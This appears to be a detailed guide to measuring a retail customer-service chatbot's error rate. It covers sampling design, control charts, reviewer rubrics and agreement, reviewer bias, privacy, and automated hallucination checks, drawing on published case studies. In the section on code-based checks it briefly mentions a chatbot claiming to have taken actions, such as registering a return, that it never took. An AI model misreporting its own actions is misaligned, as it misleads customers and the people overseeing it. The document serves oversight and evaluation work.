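
| High-stakes / other conversations read | Margin for all conversations | Margin for high-stakes | Margin for the rest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 / 900 (proportional) | 0.86 points | 5.3 points | 0.75 points |
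| 208 / 792 (Neyman) | 0.81 points | 3.7 points | 0.80 points |
| 500 / 500 (even) | 0.94 points | 2.4 points | 1.0 point |

The overall gain is small because 90% of the conversations are in the other stratum, so most of the uncertainty comes from there whatever the retailer does. Stratifying helps more when errors are concentrated in a small group. *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology* (Barnett, 2021), an assessment that Google commissioned and paid for, gives a hypothetical example in which reviewers watch 4,000 sampled views in a day and 0.2% of all views break the rules. Software has sorted the videos by risk. The riskiest 1% of views gets 6.4% of the sample, and the safest 80% gets about half. The standard error is 0.054 percentage points, against 0.071 for a simple random sample of the same size. Using nine strata instead of five lowers it only to 0.052, so a few well-chosen strata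 are enough.

Neyman's formula also requires error rates that the retailer doesn't know in advance. YouTube started with educated guesses and now revises its sample sizes daily, using the rates of the previous 90 days. Barnett suggests considering a 30-day window, because rates from a longer one may be out of date if they change quickly.

Bad guesses about the strata can make the estimate less accurate. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used automatic scores to decide how many human labels each stratum should get in tests of 19 question-answering systems. Compared with a proportional split, this reduced the mean squared error for 13 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but increased it for the other six, by up to 71.7%. In the worst case, the scores indicated so little uncertainty about one stratum that the formula cut its labels from 25 to 5, although people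 judged 23% of the answers there to be unsupported. The paper recommends starting with a proportional split. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) finds that using automated scores to guide the sampling saves most when the scores are reliable in some strata and poor in others. An operator has to establish first whether that is the case.

The even split doesn't depend on such a delicate estimate. The retailer chooses it because high-stakes errors hurt customers the most, and accepts an overall margin 0.08 points wider than with the proportional split. Reviewers now read 1 in 60 high-stakes conversations, including roughly 233 about returns, and 1 in 540 of the rest.

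The results then need weighting. Suppose reviewers find 40 errors among the 500 high-stakes conversations and 7 among the other 500. Adding these up gives 47 in 1,000, or 4.7%, which is more than double the true rate because high-stakes conversations make up half the sample but a tenth of the total. The correct estimate multiplies each stratum's error rate by its share of all conversations:

0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1.4% = 2.06%

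Each high-stakes conversation in the sample represents 60 conversations and each of the others represents 540, so the estimated total is 40 × 60 + 7 × 540 = 6,180 faulty conversations. The retailer can calculate a rough margin of error for the overall error rate as 1.96 × √(Σ W²p(1 − p)/n), where W is a stratum's share of all conversations and the sum runs over the strata. It should treat this margin with some caution, because the formula relies on the textbook normal approximation and the sample from the larger stratum contained only seven errors. The Wilson interval for that stratum's error rate runs from 0.7% to 2.9%.

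The software that sorts conversations into strata will make mistakes, such as filing an oddly worded return request under "everything else". These mistakes don't bias the estimate as long as each conversation keeps the weight of the stratum it was drawn from. Moving a conversation to the correct stratum after reading it, and changing its weight to match, would bias the estimate.

### How long one fault goes unnoticed

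The even split also finds high-stakes errors sooner. Suppose the outdated returns article misleads customers in about 950 conversations a month, or 32 a day. A simple random sample would take about 9.5 days on average to include one of these conversations, and by then the article would have misled about 300 customers. With the even split, reviewers read one in 60 high-stakes conversations, so the averages fall to about 2 days and 60 customers.

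These figures are averages. There is a 5% chance that the wait will be at least three times as long, which means about 28 days and 900 customers for the simple random sample, or 6 days and 180 customers for the even split. The figures also assume that reviewers read each day's draw promptly. A team that draws its sample at the end of the month will wait about two weeks longer on average.

Reviewers may not recognise every wrong answer they read. If they flag three-quarters of them, the averages rise to 400 customers for the simple random sample and 80 for the even split. The averages rise further if the first example looks like a one-off and nobody investigates until the second.

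This last point is one reason Kaizo advises teams not to start with a random sample. According to its guide, a chatbot's failures are systematic, and a small random sample will either miss a fault or turn up one case that looks like an outlier. Kaizo recommends reading a few dozen conversations from each of several suspicious groups, beginning with those the bot closed without human help. The argument is sound for small random samples, since fifty conversations would have only a 15% chance of including the returns fault. But a thousand would have a 96% chance, and the even split would include about 16 examples in a month, which are hard to dismiss as outliers. A company that read only the suspicious groups would also never learn its overall error rate.

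The even split also helps with the rare gift-card fault. If all 30 of those conversations are in the high-stakes stratum, the chance of reading at least one in a month rises from 9.5% to about 40%. However, errors in other conversations take longer to find. A wrong delivery promise for a new courier would reach an average of 540 customers, instead of 300, before a reviewer read an example. The retailer can accept that because most of those customers will find out when the parcel fails to arrive.

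### Auditing a million conversations a day

Sushi Kumar, chief executive of the testing company Cyara, argues that "Humans aren't built to audit machines at scale" and that one person can't possibly review a million conversations a day (Roche, 2026, *Human Oversight Can No Longer Protect Customers From AI Hallucinations*). Kumar would keep people as a checkpoint but rely mainly on automated testing, which Cyara sells.

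A company with too many conversations to read can still measure its error rate, because precision depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of conversations. The margin of error for a simple random sample includes a factor of about √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of conversations sampled and N is the total. For a sample of 1,000, the factor is 0.998 if the total is the retailer's 300,000 conversations and 0.99998 if it is 30 million, which is a month at a million a day. If 2% of conversations contain an error, the margin is ±0.87 percentage points in both cases.

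This works at a huge scale at YouTube, where reviewers check thousands of sampled views a day. The company estimated that 0.18% of views in the first quarter of 2021 broke its rules, with a margin of error of 0.01 percentage points. It needs such a large sample because violations are so rare that a margin of 0.87 points would be useless.

Kumar's objection is stronger for individual faults and individual customers. Suppose a chatbot has 30 million conversations a month and reviewers still read only 1,000 of them. A fault that affects the same share of conversations as the returns error would still take 9.5 days to appear in a simple random sample, but by then it would have misled 30,000 customers instead of 300. A fault that affects 950 customers a month would have only a 3% chance of appearing in that month's sample. To limit the number of people each fault misleads, an operator has to read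 more conversations as volume grows, or find faults some other way.

A sample also cannot identify all the customers who need a remedy. As Barnett notes, YouTube's estimate shows roughly how many violating views fall outside the sample, but not which ones. The retailer's simple random sample would contain about 20 of the month's 6,000 faulty conversations. To help the other 5,980 or so customers, staff would have to trace the 20 errors to their causes and search for everyone else who received the same answers.

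### Telling a real change from chance

An error rate measured once soon goes out of date. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists what can shift after launch, including the model, the users, the questions they ask and the documents the system searches. Roche adds that businesses often get no clear warning of how a model update could affect their customers. The retailer therefore needs to compare each month's result with earlier ones, without investigating every change.

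A control chart is a simple tool for this. Staff plot each month's error rate around a centre line, p̄, which is the average rate over a stable period. They add limits on both sides, which University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives as:

p̄ ± 3 × √(p̄(1 − p̄)/n)

In most cases, a stable process stays within the limits more than 99% of the time, so a point outside them needs an explanation. Narrower limits would catch changes sooner but raise more false alarms. With the even split, each stratum needs its own chart, because the formula assumes every conversation in the sample had the same chance of selection.

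For the high-stakes stratum, with a usual rate of 8% and 500 conversations read a month, the limits are 4.4% and 11.6%. A jump to 16% after a bad model update would almost certainly cross the upper limit in the first month. A rise to 12%, which would mislead 1,200 more customers a month, would have only a slightly better than even chance of crossing it.

The chart is even worse at detecting a single fault. If the outdated returns rule adds 950 errors a month, the high-stakes rate rises from 8% to about 11.2%. That is still inside the limits, and the chart has roughly a one-in-three chance of signalling in any given month. But by the end of the first month, reviewers will have read about 16 conversations containing the same wrong rule. Noticing that repetition is a much better way to detect the fault than waiting for the chart to signal, so reviewers should record what was wrong with each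 answer, not just that it was wrong.

Smaller, lasting changes show up as a run of points on one side of the centre line. *The Aggregate Point Rule for Identifying Shifts on P Charts* (Wheeler, Davis and Brilli, 2018) describes a rule popular in hospitals, which treats eight points in a row on one side as evidence of a shift. On a monthly chart this takes at least eight months. Plotting daily results would be faster, but the rule assumes that points are about equally likely to fall on either side of the line, which may not be true when errors are rare. On a typical day, the retailer's reviewers read about 17 conversations outside the high-stakes stratum, and on 80% of days they would find no errors. Those days all fall below the line, so any given eight days have about a 17% chance of forming a run, and the retailer would repeatedly conclude that the chatbot had improved when it hadn't.

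Wheeler and colleagues propose pooling at least four suspicious points and testing them as one. If the high-stakes rate is 10% for four months in a row, each month is within its own limits, but the pooled sample of 2,000 conversations has an upper limit of 9.8%, so the four months together show a change. The eight-point rule would need another four months to confirm it. However, staff choose which points to pool after looking at the chart, and someone who tries enough combinations will eventually find one that crosses the limit by chance. It is better to choose the points in advance, for example by always testing the latest four months.

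### Targeted samples are not error rates

Reviewers will also read conversations that they didn't draw at random, such as those behind complaints. This is a good way to find faults, but the share of errors among these conversations isn't an estimate of the chatbot's overall error rate. If 90 of 200 complaints involve a wrong answer, the retailer can't conclude that its chatbot is wrong 45% of the time.

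This mistake is harder to notice in a trend. Suppose the retailer makes its complaint form easier to find, and more customers use it to complain about slow couriers. The share of complaints that involve a wrong answer might fall from 45% to 30% even though the chatbot hasn't changed. On a graph of errors found per conversation reviewed, this would look like a marked improvement.

Drug regulators have dealt with the same problem for years, because doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily and report some far more often than others. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulatory guidance advises against using these reports to classify how common a side effect is. For effects reported only after a drug goes on sale, the guidance suggests applying the rule of three to the number of patients in the trials, although this can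 overstate how common some effects are.

Conversations chosen for a purpose can sometimes still be used to estimate results for the whole set. Adobe selects a small, varied set of questions to its AI assistant for experts to annotate, and found that the results for this set were closer to those for all its annotated data than a random sample's were. Adobe could make this comparison because it already had the full set of annotations, which the retailer will never have for 300,000 conversations.

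The retailer's software should therefore record why each conversation reviewers read was chosen and how likely it was to be selected. Only conversations from the random draw count towards the error rate. If a customer complains about a conversation that the random draw also picked, it stays in the estimate at its usual weight. Dropping such conversations because another team has already dealt with them would remove the ones most likely to contain errors.

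## Deciding whether an answer was wrong

The retailer's error estimate depends on reviewers marking the 1,000 conversations correctly. The reviewers need a fixed procedure, and the retailer needs to know how many errors they miss when they follow it.

### Reading one conversation

Suppose a customer's order of in-ear headphones and a phone case arrived on 3 June. On 10 June the customer asks whether they can return an opened item. The chatbot replies that customers can return opened items within 14 days of delivery. It adds that the order arrived on 3 June, that the deadline is 17 June, and that the refund takes up to five working days once the parcel reaches the warehouse. The customer thanks the chatbot and says the headphones hurt after ten minutes anyway. The chatbot then gives the returns address.

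The reviewer opens the conversation alongside the retrieved passages and the order record, and reads to the end before marking anything. The customer's first message doesn't make clear which item they mean, but in the second they complain that it hurts, which rules out the phone case in their order. A reviewer who saw only the first question and answer would have to guess which item the customer meant.

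Before judging the reply, the reviewer looks up the returns policy in force on 10 June and lists what a complete answer about this order has to cover. The date matters because the same reply would have been right on 10 May if the retailer began refusing opened in-ear headphones on 12 May. The retailer therefore has to keep every old version of its policies with start and end dates, and note any rule that depends on the date of purchase rather than the date of the conversation. Reviewers should work from that archive and not from the passages the chatbot used, which may be out of date.

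The reviewer then splits the reply into statements and checks each one.

| Statement | Checked against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can return opened items within 14 days of delivery | Returns policy on 10 June | True as a general rule |
| The order arrived on 3 June | Order record | True |
| The deadline is 17 June | 3 June plus 14 days | True |
| The refund takes up to five working days | Refund policy on 10 June | True |
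| The retailer refuses opened in-ear headphones | Reviewer's own list | Missing from the reply |

The retrieved passages support all four statements in the reply, so the answer is grounded. The reviewer finds the error only by comparing the reply with the list. The reviewer records the conversation as wrong, the error type as a missing exception and the severity as low, because the customer loses about £4 in postage, which the retailer can repay. The reviewer also notes that the search never retrieved the exclusion, which will save time for whoever investigates the cause.

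The reviewer would still mark the conversation as wrong if the customer had never mentioned the pain. An error is material if it *could* change what a customer does, and this one could because the order contained headphones.

Writing the list first takes about a minute, and busy reviewers will be tempted to skip it. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models find facts missing from AI-written notes of medical consultations. Most models that judged the note as a whole did little better than chance, even when they also scored a complete version for comparison. Two methods that first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the complete notes. The list may help people less than it helps models, because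 the earlier research reviewed in the paper doesn't suggest that people find omissions harder to spot than false statements.

Comparing the reply with a model answer written by an experienced agent would be quicker, but people leave things out too. Fox and colleagues checked 98 reference notes written by clinicians against transcripts of the same consultations. By their strict standard, every note had at least one material discrepancy. The notes came from two collections, which averaged about 11 and 7 discrepancies per note.

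### Yes-or-no questions and a severity scale

The retailer turns the procedure into six questions:

1. Did the chatbot answer the question the customer meant, about the right item?
2. Was every statement about the rules true on that day?
3. Did every statement about the order match the record?
4. Did the reply include every condition and exception that applied to this order?
5. Did every action the chatbot claimed to have taken really happen?
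6. If the chatbot refused a request or declined to answer, was it right to do so?

If the answer to any of these questions is no, the reviewer asks whether the fault could change what the customer does, pays or receives. If it could, the conversation counts as wrong, and the type of error depends on which question it failed.

Reviewers who grade answers from one to five each have to invent the difference between a three and a four, even though such a scale looks more informative. The food delivery company DoorDash had this problem when it evaluated search results (not chat). Annotators graded how well a restaurant matched a search such as "healthy cheap tacos" on a four-step scale from 0 to 1 (Miao and Song, 2026, *LLM-as-a-Judge*). When DoorDash staff from several teams re-examined 35 cases, they decided that the human grade was wrong in 19 (54%). Miao and Song don't explain how staff picked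 the 35, so that percentage isn't an estimate for all the grades. But across 6,824 judgments, disagreement was low for clearly relevant results and exceeded 30% for those graded mostly relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant.

Some of these mistakes were oversights, such as not reading far enough down a menu. Miao and Song attributed more of them to the instructions, which didn't define "healthy" or "cheap". DoorDash replaced the scale with separate questions about whether the restaurant serves tacos or a close equivalent, has items under $12, and offers health-conscious options. They report that the differences between human annotators and an LLM judge (a language model that marks answers) then shrank significantly, but they give no figure. Airbnb's *Eval-driven development* has a similar rubric for the readability of listing explanations, which scores a text 0 if it has any of the listed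 faults and 1 if it has none.

Even the experts who settle disputes can be inconsistent. Miao and Song describe a café that turned up in a search for "vanilla coffee" although its menu had only vanilla milk. They write that the language model was right to reject the café, but their table of examples lists the experts' verdict as fully relevant.

Reviewers will keep finding cases that the rubric's questions don't cover, so the retailer will have to revise the questions. It should record which version of the rubric the reviewer used for each mark, as DoorDash does. Otherwise the chatbot will seem to get worse when the rubric gets stricter. The effect can be large. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which the same automated check for hallucinations, run on the same 100 medical notes under two sets of criteria, gave rates of 35.2% and 9.1%.

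Pass/fail marks treat £4 of postage and a battery fire alike, so each wrong conversation also gets a severity grade.

| Severity | Harm to a customer who follows the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Lost time, or up to £10 that the retailer can repay | Posting back headphones that the warehouse will reject |
| Medium | A larger loss that the retailer can still put right | Keeping a faulty kettle after a wrong refusal |
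| High | Danger, or a loss that the retailer can't reverse | Missing the deadline for a manufacturer's warranty |

Reviewers grade an answer by what would happen to a customer who followed it, because they rarely know what the customer did next. If two reviewers choose different grades, the retailer uses the higher one until someone resolves the disagreement. Fox and colleagues used the lower one, which makes sense for a research benchmark but less so for deciding which customers to help first.

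### How the UK government marks GOV.UK Chat

The Government Digital Service set six criteria for GOV.UK Chat. Answers should strictly follow the retrieved pages (groundedness), address the question or handle it correctly if it is out of scope (relevance and answer rate), contain only facts that GOV.UK confirms (factual accuracy), and include all necessary details (factual completeness). The chatbot should also perform consistently (reliability) and avoid inappropriate or inaccurate content that could embarrass the government (reputational safety). The reply about the headphones would meet the groundedness criterion but not the completeness criterion.

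Content designers and subject experts from several departments help to assess the answers. The team scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-answer pairs in the web pilot. In the later app pilot, it reviewed the answers to 1,338 in-scope questions, about half of all the questions users asked. The Government Digital Service reports that accuracy rose from 76% at its earliest benchmark to 90%, and credits its data scientists and better underlying models.

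It is hard to know how much of that rise customers would notice. The scores combine experts' marks with automated ones, and the announcement doesn't specify which answers each score covers. If the 90% came from all 1,338 answers, the margin of error would be about 1.6 percentage points, so chance alone could hardly explain a rise of 14 points. A change in the questions or the marking could explain some of it. The chatbot answered only 88% of in-scope questions. If 90% of those answers were accurate, about 79% of in-scope questions got an accurate answer.

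But the marking is strict. Assessors rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content, and many of the answers they rated inaccurate were partial. Some partial answers are deliberate, because the team designed the chatbot to offer the most relevant guidance it has when GOV.UK doesn't fully cover a question. A partial answer is much less dangerous when the chatbot says it lacks some information than when it leaves out a condition without saying so. The retailer's reviewers pass the first kind, if the chatbot did lack the information, and fail the second.

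In *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), an outside group that publishes tax guidance, reports that GOV.UK Chat left relevant information out of answers without saying so. When asked whether someone who gives a house to their sister owes capital gains tax, the chatbot said that no tax would arise. It didn't mention that tax rules generally treat such a gift as if the house had been sold at market value, so tax may be due. The group found lower accuracy than the official 90%, although it tested far fewer questions and only about tax.

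Another of its examples is harder to judge. Someone with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to give back their winter fuel payment, and the chatbot began with a confident "no". That is right only if their total taxable income, including the pension, is £35,000 or less. The reply suggested checking the threshold, but only further down. Reviewers might disagree about whether to pass this answer, because it includes the condition but many people stop reading at "no". The retailer needs a rule for such cases, for example that any condition that could reverse the answer must come in the same sentence as the answer or the next one.

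An answer can reach a defensible conclusion and still fail because it omits a warning. Bearing & Course Advisory's *The model is not the service* (2026) recounts a test reported by The Times, in which a parent's income would rise from £99,000 to £100,000. GOV.UK Chat reportedly replied that the parent would stay eligible for tax-free childcare because no upper limit affected them at that level. The limit applies to income above £100,000, so the parent might have stayed eligible, but the answer didn't warn that one more pound could end their eligibility. The article also points out that a 90% score doesn't show whether the remaining errors affect trivial questions or someone's tax, benefits or visa.

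The type of error matters as well as the number, particularly as the Government Digital Service rules out fixes aimed at single queries.

### When two reviewers disagree

Two people using the same rubric will sometimes reach different verdicts. To find out how often, the retailer asks its policy team to mark 100 of the sampled high-stakes conversations again each month without seeing the first verdict. This takes ten hours, which don't come out of the reviewers' 100. Suppose the results are:

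| | Second reader: wrong | Second reader: right | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First reader: wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| First reader: right | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The readers agree on 92 conversations, which sounds excellent. But if each had marked 10% as wrong at random, they would still have agreed on 82% of them, because 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ as the observed agreement and pₑ as the agreement expected by chance, it is:

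κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) = (0.92 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The value here is middling because the readers agreed on only six of the 14 conversations that at least one of them flagged.

Kappa also depends on how common errors are. If half the conversations contained errors and the readers still agreed on 92 of 100, kappa would be 0.84 rather than 0.56. The retailer therefore shouldn't compare kappa for high-stakes conversations with kappa for the rest. With only 100 conversations, the 95% interval around 0.56 runs from roughly 0.26 to 0.85, so the retailer should pool several months of results before drawing conclusions.

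Severity grades need written definitions even more than verdicts do. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of medical details without a rubric, the models' agreement (kappa) was only 0.18. Agreement was 0.66 with a written rubric, though part of the difference may be because that test used another pair of models and a different set of details. Two clinicians later used the rubric to grade 32 findings, each grading a separate set. They matched the existing grade on 25 findings and differed by one grade on the other seven.

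High agreement between reviewers doesn't prove that their verdicts are right. Two reviewers who rely on an outdated returns article can reach the same wrong verdict. Where reviewers disagree, the person responsible for the policy should decide and record the reason, because the case may reveal a gap in the rubric. The settled verdicts can later help calibrate an LLM judge.

### Why reviewers miss errors

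The calculations so far assume that reviewers flag three-quarters of the wrong answers, which may be optimistic. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, whether false statements or omissions. The paper also cites a 2026 study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found about half of the omissions. Checking a returns answer is surely easier than checking medical text, but the reviewers in these studies were trained and knew the subject.

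One reason reviewers miss wrong answers is that wrong answers are rare. When most items are fine, people become more likely to call the next one fine, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells when these appeared in 10% of the images, and a smaller share when they were more common.

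The retailer's errors are rarer than that. Outside the high-stakes topics, a reviewer will read about 75 conversations for each one that contains an error, which is more than a day's work. Judging cell images is very different from checking an answer against a policy, so the 51% figure shouldn't be applied here, but there is little reason to think that people reading text don't have the same problem.

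Another cause is automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort or when they had a more favourable view of AI.

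On many review forms, marking an answer as right takes one click, while marking it as wrong means choosing the error's type and severity and writing a note. This gives tired reviewers an incentive to click "right" when they are unsure. The retailer can reduce this incentive by requiring answers to all six questions for every conversation, including those that pass.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The researchers had made up the suggestions, and few hospitals would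 buy a product that was wrong 30% of the time, so the size of the effect in practice is uncertain.

The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that suited their work, whereas many of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the result. This suggests that reviewers who know the returns policy and care about the outcome will do better than contractors paid per conversation. The radiologists are a strong counterexample, though, because they were experts doing a familiar task.

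Reviewers of chatbot conversations read a fluent, confident answer before giving their verdict, although they don't receive a suggested one. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but found no study that tested this directly.

### Catching more of them

A simple remedy is to have reviewers decide on the right answer before they see the chatbot's reply. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes that people rely less on an AI system's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it. The retailer's software can hide the reply until the reviewer has read the question, opened the order and listed what the answer should contain. This would be tedious for a long conversation, so it might apply only to the first question about returns, refunds, fees or cancellations.

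Planted errors help when real errors are rare, and they also measure how many errors reviewers miss. Staff take old conversations with answers they know to be right, change a fact or delete an exception, and mix the altered conversations into the review queue. They have to check each edit carefully. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from medical notes, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. A planted error that looks odd is too easy to spot, which makes reviewers seem better than they are.

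Epping and colleagues tested a version of this with 290 people on a medical labelling platform. Everyone sorted images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. People got immediate feedback on the right answer for a third of the images, and the researchers varied how many of those showed cancerous cells. When 20% of the feedback images did, people missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged 10–15% of the other images. When 50% did, they missed fewer but wrongly flagged more.

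Each month, the retailer could add 40 planted errors and 40 known correct answers to the queue, and tell reviewers the correct verdict after each one. This would take eight extra hours and raise the share of wrong conversations in the queue from 4.7% to about 8%. The benefit would probably be smaller than in the experiment, because reviewers would get feedback on only 7% of the conversations they read instead of a third. If reviewers caught 30 of the 40 planted errors, their sensitivity would be 75%, with a 95% interval from 60% to 86%. The retailer would need to exclude planted conversations from the monthly error rate and set up the software so that nobody can contact those customers.

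A second reader can catch errors that the first misses, but the benefit depends on how their verdicts are combined. If each reader independently catches 75% of errors, sending every conversation that either one flags to a third person catches 94% (1 − 0.25²), while counting only those that both flag catches 56%. The 94% is a best case, since readers tend to miss the same errors. A majority vote can also do worse than a single reader. In the blood-cell experiment with 10% cancerous images, a majority of seven people missed more cancerous cells than one person did, because each person was already more likely than not to miss one. Reading all 1,000 conversations twice would take another 100 hours, so the retailer limits second readings to the 100 that its policy team marks and any that the first reader finds doubtful.

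An "unsure" button helps reviewers flag doubtful answers. In the field experiment, when most of the feedback people received was on normal cells, groups of nine missed fewer cancerous cells if they were asked how likely an image was to show one, rather than for a yes or no. Retailers are unlikely to pay nine people to read each chat, but a reviewer's doubt is still a good reason to ask for a second opinion.

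Shorter shifts are worth trying to reduce tiredness, but Epping and colleagues don't attribute the low-prevalence effect to fatigue. A rested reviewer still encounters only one error in 75 conversations. Mixing the high-stakes conversations with the lower-stakes ones costs nothing, and it makes errors less rare in each shift because nobody spends a whole day on those alone.

AI systems can also help reviewers find errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so the results don't show how much time a reviewer would lose checking good answers that had been flagged as wrong.

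The reviewer should give a first verdict before seeing the AI's findings. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations from an AI system can make people rely on it more, but they reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A finding that links to the exact line of the returns policy is easier to check than a paragraph of confident reasoning.

### The customer's privacy

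Customers often type more personal information than they need to, and reviewers then read it. GOV.UK Chat's pattern-matching filters can't detect an illness or a family dispute described in ordinary words, and DSIT accepts in its privacy notice that the system will process any personal data the filters miss. People can disclose too much even in public. Staff had to remove personal information from a reader's comment on the Government Digital Service's post about its pilots.

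The retailer can replace names, addresses, phone numbers and card numbers with labels such as "[name]" before a reviewer opens the conversation. The reviewer still needs the item, the amounts and the dates. If the software hides 3 June because it might be a date of birth, the reviewer can't check the return deadline. The retailer should also keep a reference number so that a separate team can find the customer later. Because of that number, the transcripts aren't anonymous and still need protection.

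Limits on access provide some of that protection. At GOV.UK Chat, only AI team members with permission can see the stored questions and answers, and the software logs all access, according to DSIT. The department keeps the conversations for 12 months. A shorter period would better protect privacy but would limit how far back an operator could search for customers who received a wrong answer.

Customers should also know that a person may read what they write. One of GOV.UK Chat's three opening messages explains how the service uses conversation data, and the app tells people not to share personal information. DSIT's privacy notice of October 2025, written for test users, explains that the service stores conversations and that clearing the history on a phone doesn't immediately delete the copy on the server, but it doesn't plainly state that staff may read the conversations. Citizens Advice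 Scotland's *Privacy Notice* (2025) for its chatbot lists the chat transcript among the data it collects and internal audit among the uses.

The retailer can be more direct by putting one sentence above the chat window: "Our staff read some conversations to check the chatbot's answers." Some customers may then ask the retailer not to read theirs. If it agrees, it should count these customers, because its error rate will no longer cover their conversations.

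## Using automated checks and customer signals to find likely errors

Reviewers read 1,000 of the retailer's 300,000 monthly conversations. Software can check all of them overnight and send the suspicious ones to a person. Customers also give signs that an answer was wrong, such as complaining or writing again about the same order. But each kind of check misses certain errors, and all of them can miss an answer based on an outdated article.

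### Facts that plain code can check

The cheapest checks to run don't use a language model. Code can test whether every web address in a reply leads to a real page. It can also check every fee in the reply against the price list, which would catch the invented 15% restocking fee because the list contains no such fee. For deadlines, it can add 14 days to the delivery date in the order record and compare the result with the deadline in the reply.

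Code can also catch a chatbot claiming to have done something it hasn't. If the chatbot tells a customer that it has registered a return, the log of its tool calls should contain a matching request. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) divides the checking between code and language models in a simulated shop with 10,000 products. A language model lists the concrete claims in each reply and sorts them into actions, numbers and descriptions. Code compares the actions with the log, and the numbers with the catalogue and the customer's basket. An LLM judge checks only the descriptions, comparing them with the catalogue entry.

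Code can't establish whether a page or an amount answers the customer's question. A working link to the returns article shows only that the article exists. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* reports that, on questions their documents covered, 98% of CustomGPT.ai's wrong answers cited sources and all of Gemini's wrong answers came with supporting passages. Requiring a source for every answer would have stopped almost none of these errors.

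### Checking whether a passage supports a statement

In a support check, a language model receives the customer's question, the retrieved passages and the reply, and judges whether the passages back up each statement in the reply. Fin's *An Actor-Critic Approach to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) includes the full instructions for one such check, written for a customer service chatbot. The model must go through the reply line by line, quote any sentence that the passages don't support, give a reason and rate how serious the problem is.

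*Detecting hallucinations with LLM-as-a-judge*, by Biswas and Vernier, describes a check from the monitoring company Datadog in which the model must quote both the sentence in the reply and the part of the passage that contradicts it. These quotes also show a reviewer where to look. The check separates contradictions from claims that the passages don't mention, and an operator can choose to ignore the unmentioned claims.

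The wording of the instructions changes the results a lot. On 2,700 human-labelled examples, GPT-4o, a now dated model, caught 83% of the hallucinated answers with Datadog's instructions, and 79% of its flags were correct. With another company's instructions, it caught only 68%, but 91% of its flags were correct.

Fin's chatbot rewrites an answer when the checker flags it, and hands the customer to a person after three failed attempts. In a test on 148 known hallucinations, this process removed 75% and sent 19% to a person. In the other 6%, the chatbot rephrased the false claim and the checker did not flag it. The real share of missed hallucinations is probably higher, because the team had used the checker to collect some of the examples, so the test contained too few of the errors that the checker tends to miss.

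False alarms are a bigger problem in conversation than in plain question-answering. *HalluDetect* (2025) describes a detector that found 81% of a consumer-law chatbot's hallucinations, and 55% of the detector's flags were correct. Two off-the-shelf detectors found 97–98%, but only about 30% of their flags were correct, because they also flagged suggestions, questions and common sense. A retailer's chatbot produces many of these, such as "You may want to keep the box."

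A check can do well on a test that contains too few errors to show how many it would miss. *AUTOSUMM* (Gupta, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how the bank NatWest checks AI-written summaries of customers' calls. Software compares the names, dates and amounts in each summary with the transcript. Where they don't match, it finds the most similar part of the transcript and tests whether that part implies the sentence in the summary. The software's verdicts agreed with human labels on 75 of 76 summaries, but only six or seven of the summaries contained a hallucination.

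Support checks also miss omissions, such as the headphone exclusion, because they examine only what the reply contains.

### Asking the same question several times

Another method needs no reference document. Software sends the chatbot the same question perhaps ten times, and a model compares the meanings of the answers. Invented details tend to vary, so one answer might mention a 15% restocking fee, another a 10% fee and a third no fee. Biswas and Vernier estimate that this increases costs five to ten times, which would be hard to justify for the retailer's 1.2 million monthly replies.

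The method fails when the chatbot makes the same mistake every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error and counts an error as one only if 15 extra answers all mean the same as the original wrong answer. In *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026), a small, older model gave ten identical answers for about 12% of its hallucinations. The share could be much higher for a retailer's chatbot, because an outdated article steers every answer towards the same wrong rule.

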